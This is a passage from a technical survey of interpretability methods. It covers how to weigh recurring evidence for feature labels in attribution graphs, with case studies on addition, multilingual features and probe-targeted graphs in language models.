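The figure of 910 is only as reliable as the two percentages used to calculate it, and researchers will usually have to guess at least one of them. If the rival predicts the feature in 40% of the prompts instead of 10%, the same four appearances multiply the odds by only 5.3. A vague rival makes the guess less reliable, because people can interpret it after the fact as predicting almost anything.

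Ruling out one alternative label also does little to rule out the others. Suppose the labels "Texas", "a US state in a question about capitals" and "a place in the southern US" start out equally likely, and the third predicts the same results as "Texas" on all five prompts. The evidence nearly eliminates the second label, but the probability of "Texas" rises only from a third to about a half. More prompts of the same kind would not raise it above a half.

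Showing that a feature recurs far more often than chance does little to support a particular label, because every serious rival label predicts that too. In the dictionary that Ameisen and colleagues trained for Claude 3.5 Haiku, about 235 of 30 million features are active on an average token, so an average feature is active on about one token in 128,000. A feature picked at random would be very unlikely to appear twice in short prompts about Texas, but two appearances rule out only the idea that the feature is unrelated to the prompts.

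### The effective number of prompts

Multiplying the ratios for separate prompts assumes that the results are independent, given which label is true. Prompts from one template break this assumption. If the feature responds to the template's wording, it will probably appear in all of them or none.

Survey statisticians have the same problem when they interview many people in one household, and their usual correction is

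effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

The average of n independent results, each with variance s², has variance s²/n. When results from n prompts have an average correlation of r, the variance of their average is (s²/n) × (1 + (n − 1)r), the same as for n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent results. For 100 prompts with an average correlation of 0.5, this effective number is 100/50.5, or about two.

| Prompts | r = 0 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.9 |
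|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 3.6 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| 20 | 20 | 6.9 | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 9.9 | 2.0 | 1.1 |

The effective number never exceeds 1/r, however large n gets, so adding templates is far more useful than adding prompts to the same template. Ten templates with ten prompts each, correlated at 0.5 within a template and uncorrelated between templates, have an effective number of about 18. A hundred prompts from a single template, with the same correlation of 0.5, have an effective number of about two.

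A large likelihood ratio can shrink sharply under this correction. If the five varied prompts about Texas had a correlation of 0.5, they would be worth about 1.7 independent prompts. The odds would then change by a factor of roughly 910 to the power 1.7/5, or about 10, rather than 910.

The twenty prompts about Texan capitals would not help choose between the two labels even if their results were independent, because both labels predict the same result on every prompt. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, which is a separate problem from correlation between the results.

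### Which prompts count as varied

The usual advice is to use varied evidence. Schupbach, in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning*, argues that in actual science, tests can count as varied even if one being misleading makes it more likely that another is too. Robert Brown saw pollen grains jiggling in water in 1827, then saw the same motion in inorganic dust. The two experiments shared the water, the lighting and the way of suspending the particles, so anything wrong with one could easily be wrong with the other. Physicists still count them as diverse evidence that moving molecules cause the motion.

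All the attribution graphs for a feature share a model, a dictionary and usually a pruning threshold, so their possible errors are never independent.

Schupbach's alternative, detailed in *Robustness Reexamined* (Harris, 2025), defines diversity by the explanations that a test can eliminate. A new test adds diversity if the hypothesis strongly predicts the result and some rival not yet ruled out strongly predicts the opposite. The dust was a good test because one rival explanation was that pollen moved by some sexual drive, which dust lacks. Whether the dust experiment resembled the pollen experiment in other ways didn't matter.

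This carries over well to feature labels. The table gives the predictions of three labels for four prompts.

| Prompt asks for | "Texas" | "A US state in a question about capitals" | "A place in the southern US" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The capital of the state containing Dallas | present | present | present |
| The state where the Alamo stands | present | absent | present |
| The capital of the state containing Oakland | absent | present | absent |
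| The state where jazz began | absent | absent | present |

If the feature appears on the Alamo prompt, the label about capitals is probably wrong. The Oakland prompt then adds little, because it tests "Texas" against that same label. The jazz prompt is more useful to run next because it separates "Texas" from "a place in the southern US". The feature's absence there would favor "Texas". Schupbach's conditions cover only repeated detections, but Bayes' rule also applies to absences. If the feature has a 5% chance of appearing on the jazz prompt under the "Texas" label and an 80% chance under the southern label, its absence multiplies the odds in favor of "Texas" by 0.95/0.2, or about 4.8.

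Prompts can look very different and still fail to distinguish between rival labels. Landes (2020), in *Variety of evidence and the elimination of hypotheses*, constructs cases where widely spread measurements support a hypothesis less than tightly clustered ones. In the main example, both sets of measurements are equally probable under the hypothesis, but the clustered set is less probable under its rivals, so it is stronger evidence against them. Similarly, prompts about the capital of Texas in five different languages don't help distinguish the label "Texas" from the rival label about capitals.

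Harris also raises a problem for Schupbach's account when the agreeing results come from models of the world, such as climate models, instead of from the world itself. If several models predict the same thing, the truth of the prediction explains their agreement only if we also assume that the models are good enough to detect it.

A feature's activation in an attribution graph is computed from the original model's activations, so it is a measurement of that model, but the edges describe the local replacement model. If a "Texas" feature raises the activation of a "say Austin" feature in many graphs, the conclusion that the original model works this way still depends on the replacement model being adequate. No number of graphs from the same replacement model can establish that it is.

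### When varied evidence confirms less

Bovens and Hartmann, in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, showed that the variety-of-evidence thesis can fail. The thesis holds that more varied evidence always supports a hypothesis more strongly, other things being equal. They consider a hypothesis with testable consequences and an instrument that reports whether a consequence holds. With probability r, the instrument is perfectly reliable. Otherwise, it ignores the facts and gives a positive report at random with probability a. A positive report is therefore evidence about the instrument as well as the hypothesis.

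For feature labels, the hypothesis would be that the label is correct, the consequence would be that the feature has the predicted role on some prompt, and the instrument would be the dictionary together with the graph method. A second instrument would require a separately trained dictionary.

Suppose r = 0.3 and a = 0.2, and two positive reports come in about the same consequence. If both come from one instrument, they are 11.7 times as likely when the consequence holds as when it doesn't. If they come from two independent instruments, the ratio is 9.9. A bad instrument seldom gives two positives in a row with these values, so the agreement is a good sign that the single instrument works. When r rises to 0.6, there is less to learn about the instrument, and the ratio is 72 for two instruments and 39 for one. Two instruments give the higher ratio when 2(1 − a)(1 − r) is less than 1.

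Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, objects to treating bad instruments as random. A flawed instrument may well make the same mistake each time, and under that assumption, independent sources again provide stronger support than a fully shared one. This seems the better model for attribution graphs. Running the same prompt through the same dictionary gives the same graph, so a second run can't expose an error in the first.

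But the thesis still fails in another way. In *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, Claveau and Grenier keep the systematic bias and compare testing one consequence twice with testing two different consequences. In one example, the source is reliable with probability 0.75, and each consequence holds 33% of the time if the hypothesis is true and 1% if it is false.

| | Before any report | After one positive | After a second, same consequence | After a second, different consequence |
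|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the hypothesis | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| Probability that the source is biased towards positives | 0.08 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.67 |

Repeating the test adds no support, because the second report was bound to agree with the first. A positive report from the varied test lowers confidence in the hypothesis. Even a true hypothesis would seldom produce two positives in a row here, so a source that always reports positives becomes the more likely explanation. This can happen only if a consequence is more likely to fail when the hypothesis is false than to hold when it is true. Claveau and Grenier find that less varied evidence supports the hypothesis more strongly in 28% of their parameter space when the reports share a source, and in 18% when the sources are independent.

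A correct label for a narrow feature could easily predict that the feature will be active on only a fraction of suitable prompts. For example, no feature was active on all twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completed with "during", so this might be true of a "say during" label. If a feature with such a label turned up everywhere, that would be a reason to doubt the label.

The same reasoning changes the figures for the five Texas prompts if there is a 5% chance that the feature appears on prompts regardless of their topic, perhaps because it is active on most text. The next table shows how much each result then multiplies the odds.

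| Result | No such chance | 5% chance that it appears on every prompt | 5% chance that it appears on 90% of prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 32,768 | 7.2 | 12 |
| 4 of 5 | 910 | 910 | 24 |

A perfect record is weaker evidence than a record with one miss. Even a small chance that the feature is always present removes nearly all the support from five appearances out of five, because such a feature would produce the same record. A single absence rules out that possibility and restores the full 910. If the feature is very common but not always present, the absence helps less. This last column is closer to the model in Osimani and Landes's *Formal Models of Inference for the Variety of Evidence Thesis*, where a biased source leans towards positive reports but sometimes gives negative ones. They also find cases where repeating a test with the same set-up gives stronger evidence than varying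 it.

Control prompts are an easy remedy. Suppose the researcher adds two prompts about subjects far from Texas, where the feature should appear only 5% of the time under either label, and it appears on neither prompt. If the feature appeared on all five original prompts, the figure of 12 in the last column rises to about 930. The controls make it unlikely that the feature is simply common, but they don't help distinguish between the two labels. Bovens and Hartmann describe a similar strategy, calibration, in which scientists check a dating technique on artifacts that have their dates chiseled into them.

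Philosophers still disagree about how serious the exceptions are. Claveau had also argued that a gradual increase in independence can reduce support, even if full independence beats full dependence. Landes (2021), in *The variety of evidence thesis and its independence of degrees of independence*, replies that Claveau's measure of independence is at fault. Landes and Destercke (2025), in *On the Value of Varied Evidence for Imprecise Probabilities*, found that the thesis can also fail when people use ranges of probabilities instead of single values. Claveau and Grenier treat the thesis as a rule of thumb with exceptions, which seems about right for choosing prompts. Varied prompts are a good default, but a researcher still has to ask what results to expect from them if each label were correct, and if the method were at fault.

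### Effects that the weights already fix

The calculations so far concern whether a feature appears in a graph. The feature's role also includes what it does, and the dictionary's weights determine much of that before anyone builds a graph.

For a cross-layer transcoder, the virtual weight that multiplies the source's activation is

V = (sum of the source's decoder vectors for the layers in between) · (the target's encoder vector)

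A feature's encoder vector determines what it responds to, and its decoder vectors determine what it writes to the residual stream. These vectors don't depend on the prompt. Activations are never negative, so if V is positive, the direct effect is positive whenever the source is active. Normalisation rescales the effect by an amount that varies with the prompt, but it can't flip the sign.

The same goes for output tokens. A feature's direct effect on the score for "Austin" is calculated with the vector that the model uses to score "Austin" in place of the target's encoder vector. A feature that directly raises this score in one graph will directly raise it in every other graph where the feature is active at the final position.

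*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* describes de-embedding, a calculation of the direct effect of every token in the vocabulary on a feature. For one feature in the first layer of GPT-2 small, the top tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski". These tokens suggest a feature for European surnames, mostly Polish ones, and computing them required no prompts. If "kowski" has a positive direct edge to the feature in fifty graphs, those fifty edges contain no more information than the single weight that de-embedding gives for that token.

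Counting such edges as fresh evidence can badly inflate the odds. Suppose a positive direct effect on "Austin" is three times more likely under the label than under its rival. The first observation should triple the odds. In later graphs, the sign is certain under both labels, so the likelihood ratio is 1. A researcher who tripled the odds for each of five graphs would multiply them by 243 instead of 3.

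A new graph is still informative about everything that depends on the prompt.

| Part of the role | What can change between prompts |
|---|---|
| Activation | Whether the feature is active, where, and how strongly |
| Direct effect | Its size, but not its sign |
| Effect through attention | Its size and its sign |
| Indirect effect through other features | Whether the path exists, its size and its sign |
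| Importance | The feature's share of the target's total input |

Effects through attention can change sign because each attention head has fixed weights, but the attention pattern sets how much each head contributes. Suppose one head carries a feature's effect to the target with a weight of +0.6 and another with a weight of −0.4. If attention is 0.5 on the first and 0.1 on the second, the total effect is 0.30 − 0.04 = +0.26. If attention is 0.1 and 0.7, the total is 0.06 − 0.28 = −0.22. Since the weights alone don't determine the sign, an effect through attention that has the same sign on many prompts is a finding about how the model uses the feature.

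Indirect paths depend on which other features are active. A "Texas" feature might reach the output through a feature for state capitals on one prompt and through a feature for sports teams on another. If the label implies a particular chain of steps, each new graph can confirm or contradict it, at least for the replacement model.

A feature's importance can change even if the feature itself doesn't. A direct edge of +3 makes up a quarter of the target's total input, measured in absolute value, when the other inputs add up to 9, and a tenth when they add up to 27. Labeling the feature as the main reason for an answer could therefore be wrong on a prompt where the feature behaves as before.

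### Weighting connections by how often features are active together

A feature's largest virtual weights can be read without running any prompts, but they are not a reliable guide to its role. Many virtual weights connect features that are never active together, a problem called interference.

Ameisen and colleagues checked how common such unused weights are in their 18-layer model. They took 1,000 features from graphs of addition prompts and examined all of those features' connections over about 150 million tokens of text. Even among positive weights beyond the 99.9999th percentile, a significant proportion connected features that were never active together. They call this suggestive, since a larger sample might have shown some of these pairs active together.

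Their remedy is to combine each weight with data on how often the two features are active together. The simpler version, expected residual attribution (ERA), is the average direct effect over all tokens, counting only those where the target is active:

ERA = V × E[a(s), where a(t) > 0, and zero elsewhere]

Weak activations often have little to do with a feature's main meaning, so the researchers prefer to give more weight to tokens where the target is strongly active. The resulting average effect is target-weighted expected residual attribution (TWERA), given in the previous section as V × E[a(s) · a(t)] / E[a(t)].

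The two can rank connections very differently. Suppose that, out of 100 tokens, a target feature has a weak activation of 1 on nine and a strong activation of 10 on one other. Source A is active on the nine tokens where the target is weak, and source B only on the one where it is strong. Each source has an activation of 4 when active and a virtual weight of 0.5 to the target.

| Source | Active together with the target on | ERA | TWERA |
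|---|---|---|---|
| A | nine weak tokens | 0.18 | 0.95 |
| B | one strong token | 0.02 | 1.05 |

A is nine times as important as B by ERA, but B is slightly more important by TWERA. TWERA is more useful if the target's label describes the strong activation.

TWERA inflates some tiny weights and misses inhibition. It also covers only direct effects through the residual stream, so it leaves out all effects carried by attention. *Circuit Insights* (2025) adds that TWERA's results depend on the dataset used to measure joint activity, which limits its reliability as a weight-based method.

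The dependence on the dataset is the most serious of these for judging recurrence. If the virtual weight is 0.05 and templated prompts always make the source active at 20 when the target is active, TWERA is 0.05 × 20 = 1. In ordinary text, the source might be active at that level for only 5% of the target's activity, and TWERA would be 0.05. The score of 1 therefore mostly reflects the template rather than a strong connection in the model. TWERA is partly a recurrence count, so it needs varied text for the same reasons a count of graphs does.

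### Testing a label on the graphs that suggested it

The odds calculation assumes that the researcher had a label and a rival in mind before looking at the results. But people often look at a feature's graphs, think of a label that fits, and then cite the same graphs in its support, which statisticians call double use of data.

Suppose a researcher can think of fifty possible labels for a feature, all of them wrong, and each has an independent 10% chance of fitting all five graphs. On average five labels will fit, and the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or over 99%. Finding a label that fits would then be almost no evidence that it is right. A language model that writes labels automatically can try far more than fifty.

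Under Bayes' rule, the graphs that suggested a label can count as evidence for it, but only once, and the prior odds must be those the label would have had without them. A specific label that nobody had thought of might deserve prior odds of 1 to 200 against its rival. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 910 would bring that to about 4.6 to 1, which is decent support. It would be a mistake to decide from the graphs that the label is as likely as its rival and then multiply by 910, because that counts the graphs twice. Once someone has seen the evidence for a label, it is also hard to judge how plausible the label would have seemed without it.

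The label "is" for Birardi and Paulo's layer-20 feature came from the Dallas prompt alone, so the five probe prompts were a fair test of it, and the label failed. The new label, "Say (capital)", came from the probe prompts, so its fit with them doesn't test it. Testing it requires prompts that weren't used to write it.

Researchers should test a label on held-out prompts for which it and its rivals predict different results. If a researcher writes the label "Texas" from ten questions about the capital of Texas and checks it on ten more, the label will probably pass, but so will the rival label "capitals". Before drawing the graphs, the researcher should also write down the predictions, the pruning threshold and the criteria for deciding that a feature plays the same role across graphs.

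Selective reporting can remove the support that recurrence gives a label. If someone tries thirty prompts and publishes only the ten graphs in which the feature appears, the published result would be the same under any label that allows for at least ten appearances. The calculation has to include the other twenty graphs. Similarly, if a label fails on new prompts and the researcher revises it to fit them, testing the revised label requires another new set, because the researcher has already used those prompts to write it.

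## Addition features that reappear in unrelated texts

Arithmetic is a good test of whether a feature keeps its role on new prompts. From a label such as "adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9", researchers can predict exactly which sums should activate the feature, then check every two-digit sum. In two papers from March 2025, Anthropic researchers labelled such a feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku using plain sums, then found it active in an astronomical table, a table of business costs and a list of journal citations. This is the best published evidence that recurrence can support a label.

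### The circuit for 36 + 59

Ameisen and colleagues built an attribution graph for the prompt "calc: 36+59=", which the model completes with 95. One of several parallel paths produces the last digit of the answer, and others produce its approximate size at different levels of precision.

| Path | Input features | Lookup feature | Sum feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ones digit | a number ending in 6; a number ending in 9 | _6 + _9 | sum ends in 5 |
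| Approximate size | includes "add something near 57" | near 36 + near 60 | sum is near 92 |

The underscore stands for any digits, so "_6 + _9" covers 36 + 59 as well as 16 + 89. The nearest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, so the two paths together determine the answer.

To label these features, the researchers ran all 10,000 prompts of the form "calc: a+b=" with a and b from 0 to 99. They plotted each feature's activation at the equals sign on a 100 by 100 grid, called an operand plot. A feature for one sum appears as a diagonal line, and a feature for final digits appears as a regular pattern of dots. The plot shows when the feature is active across all additions in this range, whereas top-activating texts show only a sample.

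Working from ordinary texts alone, the researchers mistook a _6 + _9 feature for a "sum ends in 5" feature because of the numbers that followed it. They corrected the label using operand plots. Of the 10,000 sums, 1,000 end in 5, but only 200 of those add a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. The two labels therefore disagree on 800 prompts, all of which the operand plot covers.

The lookup step exists because a feature can't detect a sum directly from the two numbers. A feature's input is a plain sum of contributions, one from each number, so

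input(1 + 4) + input(2 + 3) = input(1 + 3) + input(2 + 4)

Suppose each digit contributes separately to a feature's input, and the feature is active when its total input is above a threshold. The inputs for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 add up to the same amount as the inputs for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, because the same digits appear in the same positions. If the feature is active on both of the first two, it must also be active on at least one of the other two. A feature meant to detect a sum of 5 would therefore also be active on a sum of 4 or 6. A feature for a single pair of digits avoids this problem. If a 6 and a 9 each contribute 1 and the threshold is 1.5, only the two together activate it. Later features can then combine several such pairs. In the virtual weights, features for "say a number ending in 5" receive input from 6 + 9 features, 7 + 8 features and others.

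Lindsey and colleagues also asked the model for the same sum in a chat and found the same input, lookup and sum features in the graph. When they asked how it got the answer, the model described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens, but the graph contains no such procedure. This is modest evidence of recurrence because both prompts add the same two numbers, but it does rule out the features being tied to the "calc:" format.

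### Interventions on the sum

Ameisen and colleagues tested the graph by setting groups of features to the negative of their original activations in the real model.

| Features suppressed | Answer |
|---|---|
| A number ending in 6 | 98 |
| A number ending in 9 | 91 |
| _6 + _9 lookup | spread over a range of about 5 |
| Sum is _95 | spread over a wider range |

Suppressing either final-digit group also suppressed the rest of the ones-digit path but left the features for a sum near 92 mostly intact. Suppressing the features for the approximate size of either number did the reverse. This is good evidence that the two paths are largely separate.

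The individual answers are harder to explain. Without the 6, the model confidently answers 98, as if it had added 9 to itself and kept the last digit of 18. By the same reasoning, it should answer 92 without the 9, since 6 + 6 = 12, but it answers 91. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into such numbers. The fact that only the last digit changed is informative, but the 98 alone shouldn't count as a successful prediction when the same reasoning fails to predict the 91.

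The result for the lookup features is less specific to their label. The answer stays close to the correct value but is no longer exact, as expected if these features supply the last digit. A feature labelled "sum ends in 5" would probably give the same result, so the operand plot remains the main evidence for choosing between the two labels.

### The same feature in tables and citations

Lindsey and colleagues noticed the other contexts while reading the texts that activate the lookup feature. The texts came from public datasets of web text, documents and chats, and included weaker activations as well as the strongest ones. The researchers present three texts in detail.

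| Text | Numbers added | Result | Graph | Intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astronomical measurements | minute 6 + about 39 minutes | minute 45 | no | no |
| Table of monthly costs | about 26 + 9 thousand | about 35 thousand | no | no |
| Journal citation | volume 36 + 1959 | 1995 | yes | yes |

The astronomical text is a badly scanned table of start and end times for a series of measurements. The earlier measurements last 38 to 39 minutes. The next begins at minute 6, and the feature is most active where the model has to predict the end minute, which is 45. The text doesn't include an instruction to add or state the duration, so the model has to infer the duration from the earlier rows.

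In the cost table, the first two months cost $8,970 each, and from the third month on the cost rises by roughly that amount every month. The previous entry is $26,880 and the next is $35,820. Lindsey and colleagues don't say which digits the feature responds to, but they are most likely the thousands, where 26 plus almost 9 gives 35. The pattern isn't exact, since adding $8,970 would give $35,850. Costs are also close to 30% of revenue throughout, and 30% of that month's $119,600 is $35,880, which also starts with 35. The feature's activity suggests that the model is adding, but showing that the feature contributes to the answer would require an attribution graph.

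Both texts fit the label only after rounding. The measurement lasts 38.9 minutes, and the cost rises by slightly less than 9 thousand. Either the model rounds before the lookup feature activates, or the feature is less exact in ordinary text than on plain sums.

The citation is the strongest of the three. It reads "Polymer, 36, 837, 1995", where 36 is the volume and 837 is the page. The journal has published one volume a year since 1960, so the year of any volume is 1959 plus the volume number. For volume 36, this means adding a number ending in 9 to one ending in 6, which gives a year ending in 5.

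The attribution graph for this citation contains five features that Lindsey and colleagues recognised from the graphs of plain sums. They combine with two groups of features about the journal, one for founding years around 1960 and one for founding years ending in 0. The graph therefore shows a source for the 9, which does not appear in the citation as a number to add.

Lindsey and colleagues then suppressed the lookup feature in the real model. This had only a weak direct effect on the output, but it changed the prediction through the later sum and output features. When they replaced the feature with a lookup feature for _9 + _9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. The final 8 matches the second label, since 9 + 9 = 18, and would be surprising if the model had memorised the citation.

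### Why these texts support the label

The three texts have little in common on the surface. If the feature represented the equals sign or arithmetic exercises, it would be inactive in all of them. If it represented something broader, such as "numbers in tables and lists", it would be active on many other numbers in the same texts, including those that don't come from adding 6 and 9.

The label also predicts which of the ten digits will appear, so it could easily have been wrong. A broader label such as "mathematics" or "numerical reasoning" would fit almost any text with numbers in it.

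The rival label "sum ends in 5" is harder to rule out, because the result ends in 5 in all three cases. The labels differ in which digits can produce the 5. Ten ordered pairs of digits have a sum ending in 5, and two of them are 6 + 9 and 9 + 6. If all ten were equally common, three texts that activate a "sum ends in 5" feature would all add a 6 and a 9 only about once in 125 times. By the odds calculation described earlier, the texts would then favor the narrower label by a factor of about 125. That figure is too high, because the researchers chose which texts to show, and in two of them the 9 depends on rounding.

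The paper also doesn't report how many texts were examined. It says that when the feature is active there is "often" a reason to expect a number ending in 5 from adding 6 and 9, but it doesn't count the exceptions, so selective reporting could make the interpretation seem to fit better than it does.

Starting from texts where the feature is active can reveal activity that the label doesn't explain, but it misses texts that require adding 6 and 9 but don't activate the feature. The operand plot shows both kinds of error for plain sums. Nothing comparable exists for ordinary text.

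Citations would make such a test fairly easy. The passage that contains the *Polymer* citation also cites volume 1 of *Tissue Engineering*, from 1995. If that journal also publishes one volume a year, the year is 1994 plus the volume number, so the last digits being added are 4 and 1. The feature should be active there if it represents "sum ends in 5" but not if it represents "_6 + _9". Lindsey and colleagues discuss only the *Polymer* citation, but sorting a few hundred citations by their last digits would show how often the feature is active where it should be and where it shouldn't.

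In a related example, the model adds two numbers as a step towards a different answer. It completes the prompt "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==" with 27, and the graph contains features for 4 + 5. As they would on a plain sum, these features push the model towards saying "9", which is wrong here. Together with features that respond to the type of expression, they also activate later features that use the 9 as an intermediate step towards 27.

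If a recurring role had to include the same effect on the final answer, the 4 + 5 features would not meet that definition on this prompt, even though they still represent the same addition. For a feature in the middle of a calculation, it is more useful to compare the intermediate results it contributes to across prompts.

None of this explains how the model detects that a text requires addition. In the citation, the model has to identify the journal, retrieve its founding date and pass on the right digits before the lookup feature can be active. Lindsey and colleagues leave that question to future work.

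### Features shared between languages

Lindsey and colleagues found a second kind of recurrence when they asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The three graphs have the same general structure. Features for smallness and for antonyms lead to features for largeness, while separate features track the language and select the right word.

The researchers counted 27 features in the groups they considered multilingual. Of these, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 appeared in all three pruned graphs. The recurrence rate is therefore 74% if a feature only has to be active, or 37% if it also has to influence the answer enough to survive pruning.

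They then replaced parts of the circuit with features from other prompts.

| Part replaced | Replacement | Result in each language |
|---|---|---|
| Antonym features | synonym features from an English prompt | a synonym of "small" |
| Features for small size | features for heat from an English prompt | an antonym of "hot" |
| Features that detect the language | those for another language | the answer in the new language |

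The features for synonyms and for heat came only from English prompts, so their effect in French and Chinese is a test on new prompts. The synonym swap needed a strong intervention, with the new features set to six times their usual activation, although the answer began to change at about four times in all three languages. These interventions changed whole groups of features, so they support the group labels more than the label of any single feature.

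The English and Chinese prompts share almost no words, so this evidence counts strongly against labels based on particular words. It helps much less in distinguishing between labels based on meaning, because all three prompts ask the same question. A feature would be expected to appear in every language whether its correct label was "antonyms" or "the opposite of a size adjective". The swap to "hot" is more helpful because it shows that the rest of the circuit also works for an adjective unrelated to size.

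The multilingual features for saying "large" often have stronger direct effects on the English words than on their translations. Other languages depend more on their own language-specific features.

To test whether sharing extends beyond antonyms, Lindsey and colleagues had Claude translate paragraphs on many topics into French and Chinese. For each layer, they measured the Jaccard overlap between the features active in two language versions of the same paragraph. Because some features are active on most text, they used the overlap between unrelated paragraphs in the same two languages as a baseline. Sharing was highest in the middle layers and low near the first and last layers. It was also greater in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model, especially between languages with different scripts.

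Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, asked whether this depends on English dominating the training data. They trained small models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese, with the share of English ranging from 20% to 90%, and trained a cross-layer transcoder for each. For every feature, they counted the text sequences in each language that activated it and computed

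multilingual score = −(sum over languages of p × log p) / log 5

where p is one language's share of those sequences. A feature that is active in only one language scores 0. One split evenly between two languages scores 0.43, and one split evenly between all five scores 1.

In the 12-layer models, the average score rose in the middle layers and fell towards the output, whatever the share of English in the training data. A model trained with no English showed the same pattern, peaking in layers 5 and 6. The pattern also appeared in Llama-3.2-1B, a larger model from Meta, but not in 4-layer models trained on children's stories. So the sharing doesn't depend on one company's model or on English, though it may require a certain depth.

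The score is weaker evidence than the translation test because it shows only that a feature is active in several languages, not that it is active on the same meaning in each. For example, a feature for commas could score close to 1.

Harrasse and colleagues also tested features that control the output language. They set the late-layer features for one language to zero and added those for another, using activations from translated prompts. The right word in the new language rose substantially in the model's ranking, but making it the top prediction usually required changing more features or trying several intervention strengths.

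Like Lindsey and colleagues, they also found early features in their graphs that indicate the output language after an opening quotation mark, as in the antonym prompts. These features weren't consistently present on other kinds of prompt, so someone who studied only antonym prompts could easily have mistaken them for general language detectors.

### Reusing an addition feature without using a table

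The citation and the operand plot support the claim that one feature is active when the model adds numbers ending in 6 and 9, and that it helps produce a result ending in 5. The recurrence of this one feature doesn't establish the broader claim, made by Lindsey and colleagues, that the model adds by looking up pairs of digits in a memorised table.

A later update on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread calls the lookup description accurate in some sense, but says it "misses key structure in the model" and is highly inefficient. A dictionary that captured all of a model's computation this way would probably need an astronomical number of features. The update points to research suggesting that models arrange numbers geometrically, so that simple transformations can do the arithmetic. In one such account, *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that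 three mid-sized models represent numbers as a helix.

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) gives direct evidence that a model can reuse addition without a table. When Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?", it first adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. It uses the same mechanism for weekdays, hours and ordinary sums.

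The researchers copied part of the model's internal state from one prompt into another. Copying from "6+8=" into a question about months should make the model answer "February", whatever the question was. Transfers from sums gave the predicted answer at least 40% of the time for months, weekdays and hours. Copying from a question about August into an ordinary sum should make the model answer 14. Transfers from months to sums gave the predicted number, or that number plus 100, in over 60% of cases, and never made the model answer with a month.

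These transfers are a stricter test of a shared role than seeing one feature active in two places, because the second task has to be able to use the result from the first. They also don't depend on a learned dictionary. They support the idea that models reuse addition in unfamiliar settings, although they come from a different model than Claude 3.5 Haiku.

Feucht and colleagues traced much of the addition mechanism, which looks quite different from a lookup table, to 28 MLP neurons in one layer. Setting these neurons to zero cut accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%. When they were kept and every other MLP neuron in the layer was removed, accuracy was still 86%. The neurons fall into groups whose responses repeat every 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100 as the sum increases. Within each group, several neurons together indicate the sum's position in the cycle.

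Such a system could produce the last digit of 36 + 59 without anything that stands for "6 + 9". The group with period 2 would indicate that the sum is odd, and the group with period 5 would indicate that it is a multiple of 5, so the last digit must be 5.

A dictionary could still describe this calculation with lookup features. Each neuron in Llama-3.1-8B multiplies two quantities. When the task involves months, weekdays or hours, about 17 of the 28 neurons have one quantity that depends on the first number and another that depends on the second. Multiplication avoids the constraint that makes a lookup step necessary. A standard transcoder feature only adds its inputs and applies a threshold, so a transcoder trained on this layer would probably have to split the calculation into many narrower cases, some of which might look like table entries.

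The periodic account is also incomplete. It doesn't fit the features that Ameisen and colleagues found in Claude 3.5 Haiku for answers that start with particular digits, such as 95. They also say their features may not divide up the calculation in the simplest way. The label "_6 + _9" can be right under either account, because it describes when the feature is active and what it contributes to, and under both accounts adding a 6 and a 9 must give a final digit of 5.

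## When similar prompts produce the recurrence

The label for the addition feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku still fit across texts that had little in common except the sum. Most recurrence counts come from much more similar prompts, often a hundred examples from one dataset, that share a topic, a format and a source. A feature that responds to any of those can recur just as reliably as one that responds to the concept under study.

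Researchers ran into this problem before they used sparse dictionaries. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, read the sentences that most activated single neurons in BERT, an early language model from Google. For neuron 221, the top sentences from the question site Quora were questions about the meaning of songs, those from a set of Wikipedia passages began with a date, and those from online novels described someone taking an object out of a pocket or briefcase. Any one of these lists alone would have suggested a confident label for the neuron.

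The annotated neurons had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across four datasets. Both annotators saw a pattern in 80% of the lists for neurons, 82% of the lists for random directions in BERT's activation space, and only 14% of the lists of random sentences, so the patterns weren't imaginary. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the result for random directions partly to the narrowness of each dataset and partly to BERT's tendency to place similar sentences close together. The sentences furthest along any direction will therefore often resemble each other.

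Dictionary features may not do better, even though training makes each one active on few inputs. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) had language models label SAE features and score each label by how well it predicted the feature's activity. On one scoring method, the ten best features on one collection of general web text overlapped with the ten best on another by less than chance. Two random samples from the same collection also gave overlaps near or below chance on three of the four methods, so much of the instability may be sampling noise rather than dependence on the dataset. Either way, a high score on one dataset is a poor reason to trust a label on another.

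### Graphs that lead to a probe

*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) gives several examples of the same problem in attribution graphs. Its graphs explain why a concept is detectable inside the model, whether or not the concept affects the next token. For example, a model might detect abuse in a quoted message and still continue with a harmless word such as "removed". A graph for "removed" could easily leave out the features that detected the abuse.

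They first train a linear probe, a direction in the residual stream that separates examples with a concept from examples without it. If μ₊ and μ₋ are the average vectors for the two groups at the last token, then

θ = (μ₊ − μ₋) / ‖μ₊ − μ₋‖, and probe score = θ · x

where x is the residual stream vector on a new prompt. The probe score then replaces the output token as the target of the graph. A feature's role is now to raise or lower that score.

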